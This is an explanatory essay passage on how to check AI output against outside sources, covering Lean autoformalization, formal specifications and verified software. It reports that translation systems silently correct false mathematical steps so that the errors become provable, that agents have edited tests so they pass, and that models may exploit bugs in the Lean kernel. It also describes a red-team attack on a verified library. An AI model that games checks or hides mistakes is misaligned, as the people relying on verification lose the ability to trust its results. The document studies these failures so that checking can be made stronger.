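Models make such mistakes when they translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) altered valid steps in mathematical arguments to make them wrong, then tested how eight systems translated them. One altered step was "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", where the correct value is 45. A system named Kimina made x a natural number in its translation. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic a claim of the form "if A, then B" counts as true when A is impossible, so the false step became provable.

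All four systems trained specifically for translation often corrected errors silently in this way, and those best at translating valid steps did it most. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues call the behaviour a form of sycophancy. It is especially bad for anyone checking a chatbot's argument, because the translation removes the mistake before the kernel checks the argument.

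*LeanSide* (2026) describes the same tendency in a system for students' proofs. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes didn't match, and Lean wouldn't accept the statement until the system corrected the mistake.

A model asked to describe software formally may also describe the wrong program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, recounts a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of part of Etcd, a database. Etcd uses Raft, a published method for keeping several computers in agreement, and Claude returned more or less the description from the appendix of the Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but barely reflected Etcd's own code.

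One remedy is to run the description and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. The developers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the rest were known edge cases. This comparison gave good evidence that the formal description was true to Python as people use it, which the proof could not have shown.

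Another remedy is to keep the part that people must read as short as possible. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. Lean can check the proof, so reviewers only have to read the 26,000 lines. That is still a lot to read, and a mistake in those lines could undermine the proof.

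### No check is wholly independent

A sceptic could object that every check depends on something that might be wrong. Clerks mistype names, and databases have gaps. *Lean* is also software, and the post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows the possible consequences for a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

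The blogger removed the library's theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early, and then had the agent attack the library. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the software underneath every Lean program, and it also crashed the library through a part that nobody had verified. A 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory.

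No check is wholly independent, as the objection says, but the definition requires only independence from the model's answers. In practice, the test is whether a single mistake could produce both the false claim and its confirmation. The clerk could have wrongly confirmed *Varghese* only if the court's records contained an error that happened to match ChatGPT's invention. In the FinVeriQA experiment, one altered number was enough to produce the wrong answer and get it through the check. A user can apply the same test by trying to think of one mistake that would make both the answer and the check wrong. If one comes to mind easily, such as an error on a web page that both the chatbot and the user relied on, the check needs a different source.

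The objection is harder to answer when a model can interfere with the check. Agents have edited tests to pass them, and Keles notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a model has exploited a bug in the kernel. A model that could do that would partly determine the result, so the kernel would no longer be an outside source. Lean users increasingly run a separate program, comparator, to validate new proofs. The stronger the model, the more important it is to run the check where the model can't change it.

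### Claims with no available outside check

Some claims have no outside check, or none that the user can access. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can specify what an engine must do, but no formula defines a comfortable seat, and much of what people want from software is more like the seat. There is likewise no formula for checking a chatbot's opinion that a short story ends too abruptly, or that one job would suit the user better than another. Other claims may be uncheckable for now because the relevant record is private or the event has not happened yet.

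The lack of an external check for some claims doesn't make the definition too strict. If the definition counted the best available evidence as validation, a chatbot's "yes" would become validation whenever no better source was available, even though it would be no stronger as evidence. The lack of a check is also not evidence against a claim, which may still be true.

Claims like these often have parts that a user can check. A recommendation to take a job may rest on the salary, the length of the commute and the notice period, which the user can confirm in the contract and on a map. The rest is a judgement, and the user can weigh the chatbot's reasons for it as they would anyone's. The user can check a forecast when the day comes, as with Goldman's eclipse.

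When even that isn't possible, the user can sometimes choose an action that doesn't depend on the claim. A traveller who can't confirm the chatbot's time for the last ferry can take an earlier one.
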